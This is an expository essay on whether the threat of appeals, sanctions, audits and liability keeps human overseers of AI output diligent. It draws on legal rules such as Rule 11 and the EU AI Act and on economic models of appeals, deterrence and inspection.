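# Can the threat of after-the-fact challenge keep human overseers of AI diligent?

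## What human overseers of AI must check and how their work is challenged

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The overseer is the person who must check the output and answer for the result. Diligence is the effort they put into finding errors before signing. A lawyer who files a brief without reading it is not diligent, even if the brief has no errors.

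An after-the-fact challenge is any appeal, annulment request, sanction motion, lawsuit or complaint brought after the work is complete. Lawyers, judges, doctors and officials faced the threat of such challenges long before AI. That threat may make them check AI output more carefully. A good deal of law is based on the assumption that it does, but that assumption needs evidence.

### Three overseers

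Before signing a brief (the written argument that a party files with a court) drafted by an AI system, a lawyer must open every case it cites, confirm that the case exists, read enough to see whether it supports the point, and compare the brief's factual statements with the evidence. The best-known failure is the hallucinated citation, a reference to a source that the AI system made up. A database search usually shows within a minute or so whether a case exists, and anyone can repeat the search later. Finding out whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer.

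A judge or an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose authority comes from the parties' agreement, may use AI to draft the decision itself. The Frankfurt District Court has an IBM tool for its 10,000 to 15,000 airline passenger cases a year. The tool suggests facts and reasoning for a draft judgment, and a judge edits the draft and issues the decision. Bell (2025), in *Fabrication and Delegation*, gives this example and quotes a Singapore judge, Aidan Xu, who found experimental AI drafts fairly accurate but with some hallucination. To check such a draft, a judge must go back to the file and confirm that the facts come from the evidence, the reasoning answers the parties' arguments, and the law is right. The judge must also actually decide the case. Bell, who is Chief Justice of New South Wales, calls the practice of having AI write first and a human check afterwards "particularly insidious",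 presumably because a fluent draft leads its reader to look for reasons to keep it.

The third overseer is a clinician or official who approves an AI recommendation. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist who checks the tool's output properly looks at the whole scan, including the parts the tool did not highlight. Likewise, an official who properly checks a recommendation to refuse a benefit reads the whole paper file.

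These overseers' errors come to light in different ways. A court clerk can check later whether a cited case is real. A missed bleed may become apparent when the patient gets worse. For a judicial decision, there may be no outside standard at all. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure.

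### Why people skip the check

The obvious reason not to check thoroughly is time, since people adopt AI to save it and a thorough check can use up most of the saving. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts from psychology and computer science 20 minutes to review an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or a little under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study had only four groups and focused mainly on the overseers' experience of the task, so it is better evidence of how checking feels than of how often it fails.

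Staying diligent is even harder when the system is usually correct. If one output in 200 contains an error, a careful overseer reads 199 good outputs for every error they find, and finds nothing on most days. Meanwhile, the overseer comes to trust the system more, and people who trust an automated system more are less likely to catch its failures.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Psychologists documented it in aviation and other settings well before current AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the research treats it mainly as a problem of misplaced attention. Contributing factors include tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, interface design and, importantly here, the user's accountability for the outcome. Overseers can also make the opposite error of becoming too suspicious and overriding correct output, which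 harms someone too.

Deliberately skipping a check and sliding into automation bias can look the same to an outside observer. A lawyer who files without opening the cited cases knows that they skipped the check, but a radiologist whose eye follows the highlighted regions may sincerely believe that they read the whole scan. The threat of a later challenge could plausibly make the lawyer more careful, but its effect on the radiologist is much less clear.

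Faas and colleagues take from Sterz and others a list of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted overseer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. The threat of challenge mostly affects intention. It does not give overseers more knowledge, and it gives them more time only if their employer responds by cutting the workload. Gaube and colleagues warn that making humans responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it creates an illusion of control.

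### Forms of challenge

Some challenges target only the decision, not the person who made it. In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher court to overturn a ruling, which is called a reversal. The appellant must show an error, usually one that affected the outcome. How hard this is depends on the standard of review, which is how much the reviewing body defers to the original decision. Appeal judges commonly consider questions of law afresh but accept findings of fact unless they are plainly wrong. The parties pay the costs of the appeal, and a reversed judge keeps the same salary. The pressure on judges therefore comes from reversal aversion, the wish to avoid being overturned because it could hurt their reputation or career or create extra work. When someone appeals against an official's decision, the agency normally defends it and pays the costs.

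Vacatur, usually called annulment or setting aside outside the United States, is a court's cancellation of a judgment, order or arbitral award. The party that lost the arbitration normally requests it, and in most systems an ordinary mistake by the arbitrator is not enough. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, for instance, a challenger can argue that the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had conferred, as a claimant did in 2025 about an award allegedly drafted with ChatGPT. A party can also resist enforcement of a foreign award under a treaty, the New York Convention, but carries the burden of proof. Bell notes that parties often invoke the treaty's public-policy exception and that courts rarely grant it. A challenger who claims that an arbitrator secretly handed the decision to AI must prove that the arbitrator used AI and, harder still, to what extent. Even a successful challenge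 mainly burdens the parties, who may have to arbitrate again, although the arbitrator risks losing reputation and future appointments.

Other challenges target the person. A sanction is a penalty on whoever is responsible, such as a fine, a costs order, removal from the case or referral to a professional body. The court can act at the opposing party's request or on its own initiative, but it must find a breach of a rule or duty. The sanction usually falls directly on the lawyer, though a firm may pay the money.

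A client or patient who brings a malpractice or negligence suit must prove that the professional owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused a loss. If a lawyer cited invented cases in a lawsuit that would have failed anyway, the client may have no loss to prove. Insurers and employers pay much of the cost of these suits, and judges are generally immune from them. Professional discipline usually begins with a complaint to a licensing body, which must find a breach of professional standards but often need not find a loss. It can end in a warning, a suspension or the loss of a licence, penalties that fall on the professional even if they are insured.

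### From careless approval to consequence

An overseer suffers for a careless approval only if the output contains an error, someone notices it, that person brings a challenge, the challenge succeeds, and the overseer is penalized as a result. If each of the four steps after the error happens half the time, overseers are penalized for one in sixteen of the errors they let through. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it deters, so economists use the expected penalty, which is the size multiplied by the probability of incurring it.

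A careless overseer has nothing to fear if the AI system happened to be right. If it was wrong, whether anyone notices depends on who is looking. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the other side's citations, while a patient may never learn that software had a part in the diagnosis. Even experienced readers miss what they do not expect. In August 2023 an English judge, Justice Butcher, considered on paper an application to enforce a £70 million arbitral award, and it passed that first stage. The award was a forgery that borrowed heavily from an unrelated court judgment. "I was not on the lookout for fraud, and did not suspect it," Butcher later wrote, in a passage that Bell quotes. An urgent application to set the award aside stopped it before anyone could collect. It is unclear whether the forgers used AI, but the case shows how much the legal system relies on an opponent with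 money at stake to catch errors.

Many people who notice an error don't challenge it, because a challenge would cost more than they could recover. A random audit avoids this problem because it checks work chosen by lot, whether or not anyone has complained. But the auditor still has to find the error, and the finding has to matter to the overseer.

### The signing duty in US federal courts

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer, or the party if unrepresented, to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in a civil case in federal trial court. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions are supported by existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, and that its factual contentions have or are likely to have supporting evidence. Richmond (2025),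 in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, stresses that the signer cannot delegate this duty. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that a signature represents that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment". That reasoning covers a draft by a colleague, and it is hard to see why a draft by a machine would be different. Richmond also observes that lawyers too often sign by rote, though this is an impression from practice and not a measured rate.

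Rule 11 comes unusually close to testing diligence itself, because judges must ask what the lawyer knew or should have known when presenting the paper, without the benefit of hindsight. But the rule is enforced less strictly than this duty suggests. An opponent who moves for sanctions must first allow a 21-day safe harbor, in which the lawyer can withdraw or correct the paper. If the opponent finds fake cases, the lawyer can therefore avoid that motion by removing them, even though the opponent did the checking. A court that acts on its own initiative need not offer the 21 days, but courts disagree about what it must then find. Some ask only whether the lawyer's conduct was objectively unreasonable. Others, including the federal appeals court in New York, require bad faith, and a lawyer who honestly trusted a chatbot may not have acted in bad faith. Sanctions are also discretionary, and a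 judge may impose no more than is needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position from repeating the conduct.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts the main duties on organisations. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

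The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make or assist decisions about them. This notice makes it more likely that somebody will question a bad decision, and the logs give them evidence to support the challenge.

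Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in this division of labour, because the provider bears the express duty about automation bias while the deployer controls the workload and working environment that help to produce it. They also doubt that anyone could easily prove the bias afterwards. A single decision will rarely be enough, so a court would probably depend on experts who examine evidence of the working conditions, such as timestamps that suggest an overseer was not paying attention. Neither article sets a penalty for the individual overseer, so any pressure the Act creates will reach that person through an employer.

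None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and setting up national authorities had been delayed. Europe therefore has no enforcement record under either article to show whether overseers respond.

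### Correction, change of decision and diligence

Challenges make overseers more diligent only if they lead them to do more to find errors, as when a lawyer opens the cited cases or a radiologist goes over the part of the scan that the software left blank. A challenge can correct a decision, or change later ones, without having this effect. Suppose a judge signs an AI draft that misreads a contract, and an appeals court reverses. The reversal corrects the result, which would be worth having even if the judge never heard about it. After several reversals, the judge may also start to rule the way the appeals court prefers while reading no more of the file than before. Similarly, a clinician may begin to follow every AI warning because ignoring one would look bad in a lawsuit, without checking the warnings any more carefully.

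The easiest figures to collect tend to mix these effects together. A reversal rate could fall because judges are more careful, because they have learned what the higher court likes, or because fewer cases are appealed. Hallucinated citations could become rarer because lawyers check more, but also because they have stopped using AI for research or because AI systems generate fewer fake cases. To measure diligence directly, a researcher has to record which sources an overseer opens and for how long, or plant errors and count how many the overseer catches.

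## Models in which the threat of challenge produces careful work

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, gives the clearest theoretical case that the threat of appeal improves decisions. In the model, an adjudicator (a judge, an arbitrator or anyone else who decides between two parties) would prefer to decide a case wrongly, perhaps because of a personal idea of justice or a bribe. The adjudicator knows the right answer but needs a reason to give it. A second body of theory, the economics of deterrence, better fits an overseer who signs an AI draft without reading it.

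### An adjudicator who wants to avoid an appeal

The correct decision, d*, is a number, such as the sum one party must pay the other. Either party can appeal at a cost of c. The appeals court always finds d* and replaces any other decision with it. The parties and the adjudicator all know this in advance, and they also know d* and c.

A party appeals only if the correction is worth more than c. The paying party therefore appeals any award above d* + c, and the receiving party appeals any award below d* - c. Any award between those two points stands, because an appeal would cost the unhappy party at least as much as it would gain. The adjudicator picks the award they like best within that range.

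Suppose the correct award is $100,000, the adjudicator would like to give $130,000, and an appeal costs the payer $15,000. If the adjudicator awards $130,000, the payer appeals, because spending $15,000 saves $30,000. The highest award the payer has no financial reason to appeal is $115,000, so the adjudicator awards that. If an appeal costs only $5,000, the same reasoning gives an award of $105,000, which is most of the way from the adjudicator's preferred figure to the correct one, without anyone filing an appeal.

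Cheaper appeals therefore lead to better decisions. In this basic model, a full public subsidy of the parties' appeal costs would even bring the award to exactly 100, and it would cost the public nothing because no one would appeal. But errors that cost a party less than an appeal go uncorrected, however many there are. With c at 15, an adjudicator who wanted to award 110 could do so without risking an appeal.

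Shavell also includes a reversal penalty, which stands for whatever an adjudicator suffers on being overturned, such as a missed pay rise, but it plays no role. An adjudicator who insists on 130 ends up with 100, because the appeals court substitutes the correct award, but could have had 115. Adjudicators therefore stay inside the range because they want a say in the result, even if the penalty is zero. A very large penalty changes nothing because they never incur it.

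This is encouraging for courts, since nobody fines a judge for being reversed, but it depends on the adjudicator caring about the outcome. An adjudicator who signs whatever the software drafts, and has no view on whether the award should be 100 or 130, loses nothing when a higher court changes it, so a penalty for reversal would matter a great deal.

### Uncertain and one-sided appeals

The basic model cannot account for how often people appeal or how often they lose. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010) estimates that hundreds of thousands of appeals are filed in the United States each year and that about three-quarters fail.

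One explanation is that adjudicators cannot tell how costly a particular party will find an appeal. In the example, suppose an appeal costs half of all payers 5 and the other half 15, the adjudicator cannot tell which are which, and the adjudicator minds every unit of distance from 130 equally. No payer appeals an award of 105, but it falls 25 short of what the adjudicator wants. Half of the payers appeal an award of 115, and it is then reduced to 100. The shortfall is 15 without an appeal and 30 with one, which averages 22.5, so the adjudicator awards 115. If each reversal also carries a penalty of 10, the average loss from awarding 115 rises to 27.5, and the adjudicator awards 105 instead.

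Shavell proves the general version of this. When appeals are uncertain, some of them happen, and a higher penalty for reversal then brings decisions closer to the correct answer. The process now also costs money, and Shavell shows that it can cost more than the better decisions are worth.

If only costs are uncertain, the model cannot explain why most appeals fail, because the parties still know the right answer and appeal only when they will win. To explain failed appeals, the model must assume that the parties are unsure what the appeals court will do. The adjudicator then moves towards the average of what the court might decide, which can make decisions worse. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, the correct decision is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the adjudicator would choose 1 if there were no threat of appeal. The threat moves the decision to 1.49, which is wrong in either case.

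The model changes again when only one side can appeal. An applicant for a disability benefit can challenge a refusal, but usually nobody can challenge a mistaken approval. In the running example, if the payer could not appeal, the adjudicator would award 130. Shavell concludes that one-sided appeals discipline only decisions against the party who can appeal. Many officials who approve AI recommendations deal with only one party, the applicant, and could avoid every appeal by granting every application without reading it.

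Two further extensions deal with the higher courts. With several levels of appeal, the first decision can differ from the correct one by as much as the total cost of appeal across all levels. And where an appeals court can choose its cases, it may sensibly turn away those that cost more to hear than they are worth, but adjudicators will notice and make worse decisions. In one of Shavell's examples, the correct decision is 10 and the adjudicator prefers 2. The adjudicator chooses 8 when the court must hear every appeal and 6.54 when it can refuse some, and the harm from the worse decision outweighs the savings from hearing fewer appeals. In his other example, the savings outweigh the harm.

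All of this assumes that the appeals court is better than the lower court. Shavell notes that the right to appeal is worthless if both courts have the same preferences. A similar problem could presumably arise if an appeals court relied on the same AI system as the trial judge and the system made the same mistake twice.

### Appeals compared with random audits

A legal system could instead check decisions at random. To compare the two arrangements, Shavell supposes that an authority audits some fraction of decisions, corrects any wrong ones and penalizes the adjudicator. The adjudicator complies if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from a wrong decision that goes unaudited. If having 130 instead of 100 is worth 30 to the adjudicator, and the authority audits one case in ten, the expected gain is nine-tenths of 30, or 27. Because the adjudicator faces the penalty only one time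 in ten, it must be above 270.

Audits of this kind can produce the exactly correct award, which appeals do not unless they are free. But the authority has to keep auditing a tenth of all cases even when every adjudicator is behaving perfectly, because it cannot know which decisions are bad until it looks. Litigants know much more than an auditor who is new to the case, and they complain only when something is wrong, so the threat of appeal can work without anyone carrying it out. Shavell describes this as "monitoring from below by an informed party". Neither method is better in every case, and the comparison is purely theoretical, though economists have since run field trials of audits.

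Shavell suggests that the same mechanism could work outside courts if three conditions hold. Someone must be naturally placed to see what the decision-maker did, able to report it credibly, and motivated to do so. An invented citation in an opponent's brief meets all three. A missed bleed on a CT scan often fails the first condition, since the patient cannot read the scan. When an arbitrator secretly lets software write the reasons, the losing party has a strong motive but sees only the finished award. An audit might be the only way to catch cases like the last two, provided the auditor can see something the affected person cannot.

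### The missing choice of effort

In Shavell's model, the adjudicator always knows that the right award is 100. A judge who signs an AI draft awarding 130 without opening the file may have no wish to favour anybody, but does not know the right figure and so cannot lower the award to 115 to keep the payer from appealing. Even in the version of the model with uncertain outcomes, the adjudicator has a fixed amount of information and cannot get more by reading.

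The threat of appeal might well give this judge a reason to read the file. But reading takes effort, and the model leaves out both the burden of that effort and the judge's choice of how much to make. It therefore shows why a threat of appeal changes decisions, but not whether the threat makes anyone more diligent. In some models that do include effort, the threat reduces it.

### When checking pays

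The economics of deterrence supplies the missing choice. Its modern form comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) illustrates the expected penalty with a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which deters, to a first approximation, like a certain loss of $100. Accident law applies the same logic to carelessness. In the standard model set out in *liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a person takes more care as long as the money or effort it requires is less than the resulting reduction in the damages they expect to pay.

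An overseer who thought this way would compare the cost of checking a draft with the penalty they could expect for not checking it. Assume for now that a check finds every error. Checking pays if

cost of checking < (AI error rate) × (chance that an error leads to a penalty) × (penalty).

Suppose a check takes about an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300. The AI system makes an error in 10% of drafts, and the penalty for a discovered error is $20,000. (These figures are invented to illustrate the rule.) If an error has a 10% chance of leading to a penalty, the expected penalty for an unchecked draft is $200, so the lawyer saves an average of $100 a draft by signing without checking. A 10% chance is not especially low, given the number of steps between a careless approval and a penalty.

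An obviously fake citation is much easier to catch. With a 65% chance of a penalty, the expected penalty rises to $1,300, well above the $300 cost of checking. A rational lawyer might therefore look up every case name but skip the slower work of finding out whether each real case supports the argument, even though both duties come from the same rule and carry the same nominal penalty.

The AI system's error rate matters just as much. If it falls from 10% to 1%, the expected penalty for the fake citation drops from $1,300 to $130, and checking then costs more than it saves, even though the courts are as strict as before.

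| AI error rate | Chance that an error leads to a penalty | Expected penalty per unchecked draft, if the penalty is $20,000 | Penalty above which a $300 check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | $1,300 | about $4,600 |
| 10% | 10% | $200 | $30,000 |
| 1% | 65% | $130 | about $46,000 |
| 1% | 10% | $20 | $300,000 |

In the bottom row, a lawyer who cared only about money would check only if the penalty exceeded $300,000. Society may not mind if the lawyer skips a $300 check on a draft that is 99% likely to be fine. But if an error would cost the client $1 million, an unchecked draft carries an expected loss of $10,000, far more than the cost of the check, and the lawyer still has no financial reason to do it.

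People act on the chances they perceive, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in their survey, *law, public enforcement of*. If a court gets better at catching fake citations, lawyers will not change their habits until they hear about it. The overseer's estimate of the AI error rate can also be wrong. A lawyer who believes that a system errs in 1% of drafts when the true figure is 10% will behave as if the third row of the table applies, when in fact the first row applies.

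The rule also leaves out conscience, professional pride and loyalty to the client, which presumably explain much of the checking that people do. Polinsky and Shavell treat such norms as a partial substitute for enforcement. The calculation is best read as an estimate of the effect of the threat of a penalty alone.

### Checks that miss some errors

Real checks miss some errors. A check that finds only 80% of them saves the overseer only 80% of the expected penalty, so the $1,300 in the example becomes $1,040 and the $200 becomes $160. The overseer can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person would spend if the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking, quickly at first and then more slowly.

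In Lijo's main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The worker should not check at all if the AI system's error rate is below about 0.85%, which is the search time divided by the difference between the other two times (5/590). Above that rate, the best checking time grows only with the logarithm of the error rate. It is under one minute at an error rate of 1% and about 12 minutes at 10%.

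The share of drafts that go out with an error is 0.85% in both cases. As the AI system improves, the worker spends less time checking, which offsets the whole improvement. The finished work gets better only once the AI system's error rate falls below the threshold and the worker stops checking altogether. This exact result depends on how quickly errors turn up and on the worker reading to the end of the draft. If the worker stops at the first error found, a better AI system leads to slightly more errors in the finished work.

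The person who loses Lijo's 600 minutes to a missed error is often not the worker who did the checking. The threat of challenge is one way to shift that loss back to the worker. If it doubled the loss the worker expects from each missed error to 1,200 minutes, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%. The worker would spend three or four more minutes on each draft, and half as many errors would get through. So in this model a stronger threat makes people more diligent, as long as the AI system still makes enough errors to be worth checking.

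Lijo also calculates how much time is lost when a worker trusts the system too much. A worker who thinks it is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes a draft, which would look like an improvement to anyone measuring only the worker's speed. But the resulting errors take about 45 minutes to sort out, a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) give the worker a third option, doing the task by hand. The value of checking again depends on the AI error rate, the stake, the chance of detecting an error, and the effort of looking. Their model also includes the effort of redoing the task and the chance that the worker's own version is wrong. The workers are fully rational and have no automation bias, yet a very small difference in their ability to spot errors can make them switch from checking to not checking, or from doing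 the work themselves to handing it over. If that is right, an employer may get little warning before oversight fails. Huang and colleagues also find that changing workers' incentives does not always help the institution, so a bigger penalty may not help either.

### Limits on raising penalties

If few errors are penalized, the obvious answer is a bigger penalty. In Polinsky and Shavell's standard formula, the ideal fine is the harm divided by the probability that the offender has to pay. An error that does $20,000 of harm and is penalized one time in ten would call for a fine of $200,000. Becker goes further, arguing that a government could save money by catching very few offenders and fining them everything they have, because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing.

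No legal system does this to careless professionals, partly because many of them could not pay. A lawyer with $50,000 in savings has no more to fear from a $300,000 fine than from a $50,000 one. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. Fining the law firm instead partly solves the problem, since the firm usually has more money and can supervise its staff, but a lawyer who practises alone has no firm to fine. Taking away a licence can hurt more than any fine the lawyer could pay, though it is a drastic penalty for one unchecked draft.

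Proportionality limits fines further. Rule 11 allows no more than deterrence requires, and judges have mostly not read that as permission to multiply the fine whenever detection is unlikely, though an economist might. In the federal cases on AI-made citations that *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) collected, fines on individual lawyers ran from $250 to $7,500. In 2023, the court in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first federal case of this kind, called its $5,000 penalty "sufficient but not more than necessary" for deterrence (quoted in Farashahi).

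If the AI system errs in 10% of drafts and each error has a 65% chance of leading to a penalty, even a $7,500 fine makes the $300 check worthwhile, because the expected penalty is about $490. At an error rate of 1%, the expected penalty is about $49, which is less than the check costs. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the largest American penalty for AI-made citations as of May 2026 was $110,000, which a court imposed on two lawyers for 23 invented citations and eight invented quotations. That is a little over a third of the $300,000 in the example, for conduct far worse than one overlooked error.

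There are also practical reasons to limit penalties. Stigler observes that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a single fake citation meant ruin, a lawyer who discovered one after filing would have little more to lose by lying about it, and the lawyers in *Mata* did try to hide where their cases had come from. Courts also sometimes penalize people who did check, and the more often this happens, the less people gain by checking. Polinsky and Shavell add that fear of a mistaken finding can make people take excessive precautions.

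Insurance also weakens the threat. Insurers usually cannot see how carefully each lawyer checks, so they cannot preserve the incentive to check by charging careless lawyers more. In the example, an insurer that paid 90% of the $20,000 would leave the lawyer with $2,000 at risk. Even with a 65% chance of a penalty and an error rate of 10%, the lawyer's expected loss would be $130, which is less than the cost of the check. Shavell explains that insurers often respond by covering only part of a loss, which leaves the customer some reason to be careful, though less than without insurance. Insurance may weaken the threat of court sanctions less than that of malpractice claims, because, as *ABA Journal* columnist Bryan Garner notes, nobody can insure against damaging their own reputation.

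Since harsher penalties have these limits, the alternative is to make a penalty more likely. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think this works better than making it harsher. Rodriguez proposes abolishing the 21-day safe harbor for AI-generated citations, which would make a penalty more likely for each fake citation an opponent finds.

A more radical change would be to penalize the skipped check itself, whether or not the draft was wrong, so that the penalty needed would not depend on the AI's error rate. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish between penalties for causing harm and penalties for a dangerous act, whether or not harm follows, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank that has not yet leaked. The second kind can be much smaller, because the authority can impose it without waiting for the rare case in which harm occurs. If an auditor caught one skipped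 check in ten, a penalty just above $3,000 would make the $300 check worthwhile, however reliable the AI system became. But the auditor would need evidence of what the overseer did before signing. The auditor also could not rely on the parties to prompt an inquiry, because most unchecked drafts would be correct and nobody would have a reason to complain.

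## Models in which the threat of challenge fails or backfires

Shavell's adjudicator already knows the right award, but a judge who must work to find the answer may work less if an appeal is possible, since somebody else will look for the mistakes. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) shows how this can happen even if the trial judge and the appeals court want the same outcome in every case and neither favours a side.

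### Relying on the next check

In Hübert's model, either the plaintiff or the defendant deserves to win, and nobody is sure which. The trial judge chooses how much effort to put into the case, and more effort gives a better chance of learning who is right. After the ruling, the loser decides how hard to look for an error and shows the appeals court any error they find. The appeals court reverses if it is shown an error and otherwise generally defers to the trial judge. The trial judge wants the final outcome to be correct, regardless of who corrects it, and dislikes being reversed.

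Suppose a correct outcome is worth 100 to the judge, and a judge who learns nothing new has a 40% chance of ruling wrongly. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is Hübert's, for the simplest case in which whatever the judge learns is true.) Without appeals, learning the truth is worth 40 to the judge. Now suppose appeals are allowed, the losing party finds a quarter of the judge's errors, and the judge loses 20 from each reversal. A judge who learns nothing then loses an average of 30 from errors that stand and 2 from reversals, so learning the truth is worth only 32. Effort in the model is proportional to this value, so effort falls by a fifth.

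If the judge lost 300 from a reversal, learning the truth would be worth 60, and effort would rise by half. The turning point is a loss of 100, which equals the judge's gain from a correct outcome.

Appeals can improve final outcomes even when they reduce a judge's effort. With a reversal penalty of 20, a judge who would discover the truth in half of all cases without appeals discovers it in 40% with them. The judge's own rulings are then right 76% of the time instead of 80%, but appeals raise the final figure to 82%. For a more careful judge, the discovery rate falls from 90% to 72%, and final outcomes get worse, from 96% right to about 92%. A judge who doesn't care about the outcome at all has no reason to make any effort without appeals, so even a mild dislike of reversal helps.

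Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, find the same split in a model of criminal trials. Appeals encourage effort in judges who care more about their reputation than about the harm their errors do, and discourage it in judges with the opposite priorities. Appeals also deter some crime in the model because they correct some errors, so fewer defendants are guilty. A judge then gains less from work that prevents wrongful acquittals and more from work that prevents wrongful convictions. Overall, appeals could increase or reduce legal errors, and Chopard and colleagues suggest that better trial judges may sometimes be a better investment than an appeals process, even if they cost more.

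A judge cannot rely on later review to fix errors if the losing party cannot find them or the reviewing court will not correct them. Relying on review is also unwise for anyone to whom the harm of being caught in an error matters more than the result.

### Favouring the stronger party

A judge who fears reversal can work harder, but can also reduce the risk by ruling against the party with fewer resources, which is less able to find errors. In one of Hübert's illustrations, the judge loses six times as much from a reversal as they gain from a correct outcome, and preparing an appeal costs the plaintiff nearly twice as much as it costs the defendant.

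Suppose this judge thinks there is a 55% chance the plaintiff is right. A ruling for the plaintiff has a 45% chance of being wrong, and the defendant would find about 41% of such errors, so the risk of reversal is about 18%. A ruling for the defendant has a 55% chance of being wrong, but the plaintiff would find only about 28% of such errors, so the risk is about 15%. The judge therefore rules for the defendant despite believing the plaintiff is probably right.

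This only affects close cases. With these values, the judge rules for the plaintiff once they are about 56% sure, and even an unlimited aversion to reversal would raise that threshold to only about 57%. A bigger gap between the parties would raise it further. Such gaps are common. Plaintiffs had no lawyer in about 25% of US federal civil cases filed in 2016, while defendants had none in about 3%.

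Hübert proves that a judge who leans towards the safer ruling never works harder than one who rules for whichever side is more likely to be right, and works less in the close cases where the two would rule differently. This bias therefore removes some of the extra effort that fear of reversal produces. A judge who cares more about the outcome than about reversal has the opposite bias and, in close cases, rules against the stronger party, because that party is more likely to find any mistake.

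Hübert's doctoral dissertation, *Learning through Litigation* (2016), gives an example in which a judge tries to please the reviewing court. A liberal trial judge hears a woman's claim that her employer dismissed her because of her sex, knowing that a generally conservative appeals court will review the ruling. The judge may assume that the appeals court wants the employer to win, and rule that way without much work. If the evidence was so strong that even the conservative court would have sided with the woman, the judge never finds out, and the ruling appears to follow the appeals court's wishes but is wrong by that court's own standards.

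The bias towards one party disappears if both sides are equally able to appeal. It should also disappear if the reviewer does not depend on the loser to find errors, as in a random audit. Hübert stresses that the bias comes from leaving appeals to the parties, not from review itself.

### Seeking review

*Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) models judges who care only about appearing able to the people who decide on promotions. A judge's ability is the chance that their own reading of the law is correct. Earlier decisions in similar cases favor one ruling, and everyone knows how reliable those decisions are. The people who decide on promotions learn whether a ruling was correct only if the loser appeals, and the appeals court always finds the right answer.

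Only judges with some confidence in their own reading contradict earlier decisions, so contradicting them becomes a sign of ability. Losing parties are also more likely to appeal against these rulings. An able judge has reason to welcome an appeal, because having such a ruling upheld is the best way to demonstrate ability. The weakest judges follow earlier decisions because an appeal might expose their lack of ability.

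As a result, ambitious judges contradict earlier decisions too often. If judges' abilities, meaning how often their own readings are right, are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, any judge with an ability above 62.5% will follow their own reading against the earlier decisions, however reliable those decisions are. For example, when a judge who is right 70% of the time disagrees with earlier decisions that are right 95% of the time, the earlier decisions are right in about 89% of cases, but the judge still goes against them.

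Ambition leads judges to contradict earlier decisions too often, and the threat of appeal partly restrains them. Levy finds that judges do this even more if the people who promote them can recognise a wrong ruling without an appeal, as senior judges might, because contradicting an earlier decision then no longer makes a wrong ruling more likely to be exposed. Harsher review doesn't help. If the appeals court sometimes reverses correct rulings to protect precedent, a reversal is weaker evidence of a weak judge, so weak judges fear it less.

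Levy's judges do not choose how hard to work, so the model explains their decisions but not their diligence. It still applies quite well to AI if an AI recommendation takes the place of the earlier decisions. A radiologist who wanted to look better than the software might override it too readily, which would do more harm as the software improved. But the radiologist would gain from this only if someone with influence over their career could see both the recommendation and the override.

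### The inspection game

Reviewers also choose how much effort to put in. An opposing lawyer or an auditor who never finds anything will eventually stop looking. The standard model of this is the inspection game, in which the person under review and the reviewer each respond to what the other does.

Suppose the overseer loses 100 by checking a draft and 1,000 by being caught without having checked it. If the reviewer inspects 10% of drafts, the expected penalty for carelessness is also 100, so the overseer is indifferent between checking and not checking. The reviewer loses 50 by inspecting a draft and gains 200 by catching a careless overseer. If the overseer is careless 25% of the time, an inspection gains the reviewer 50 on average, which offsets the loss, so the reviewer is indifferent too.

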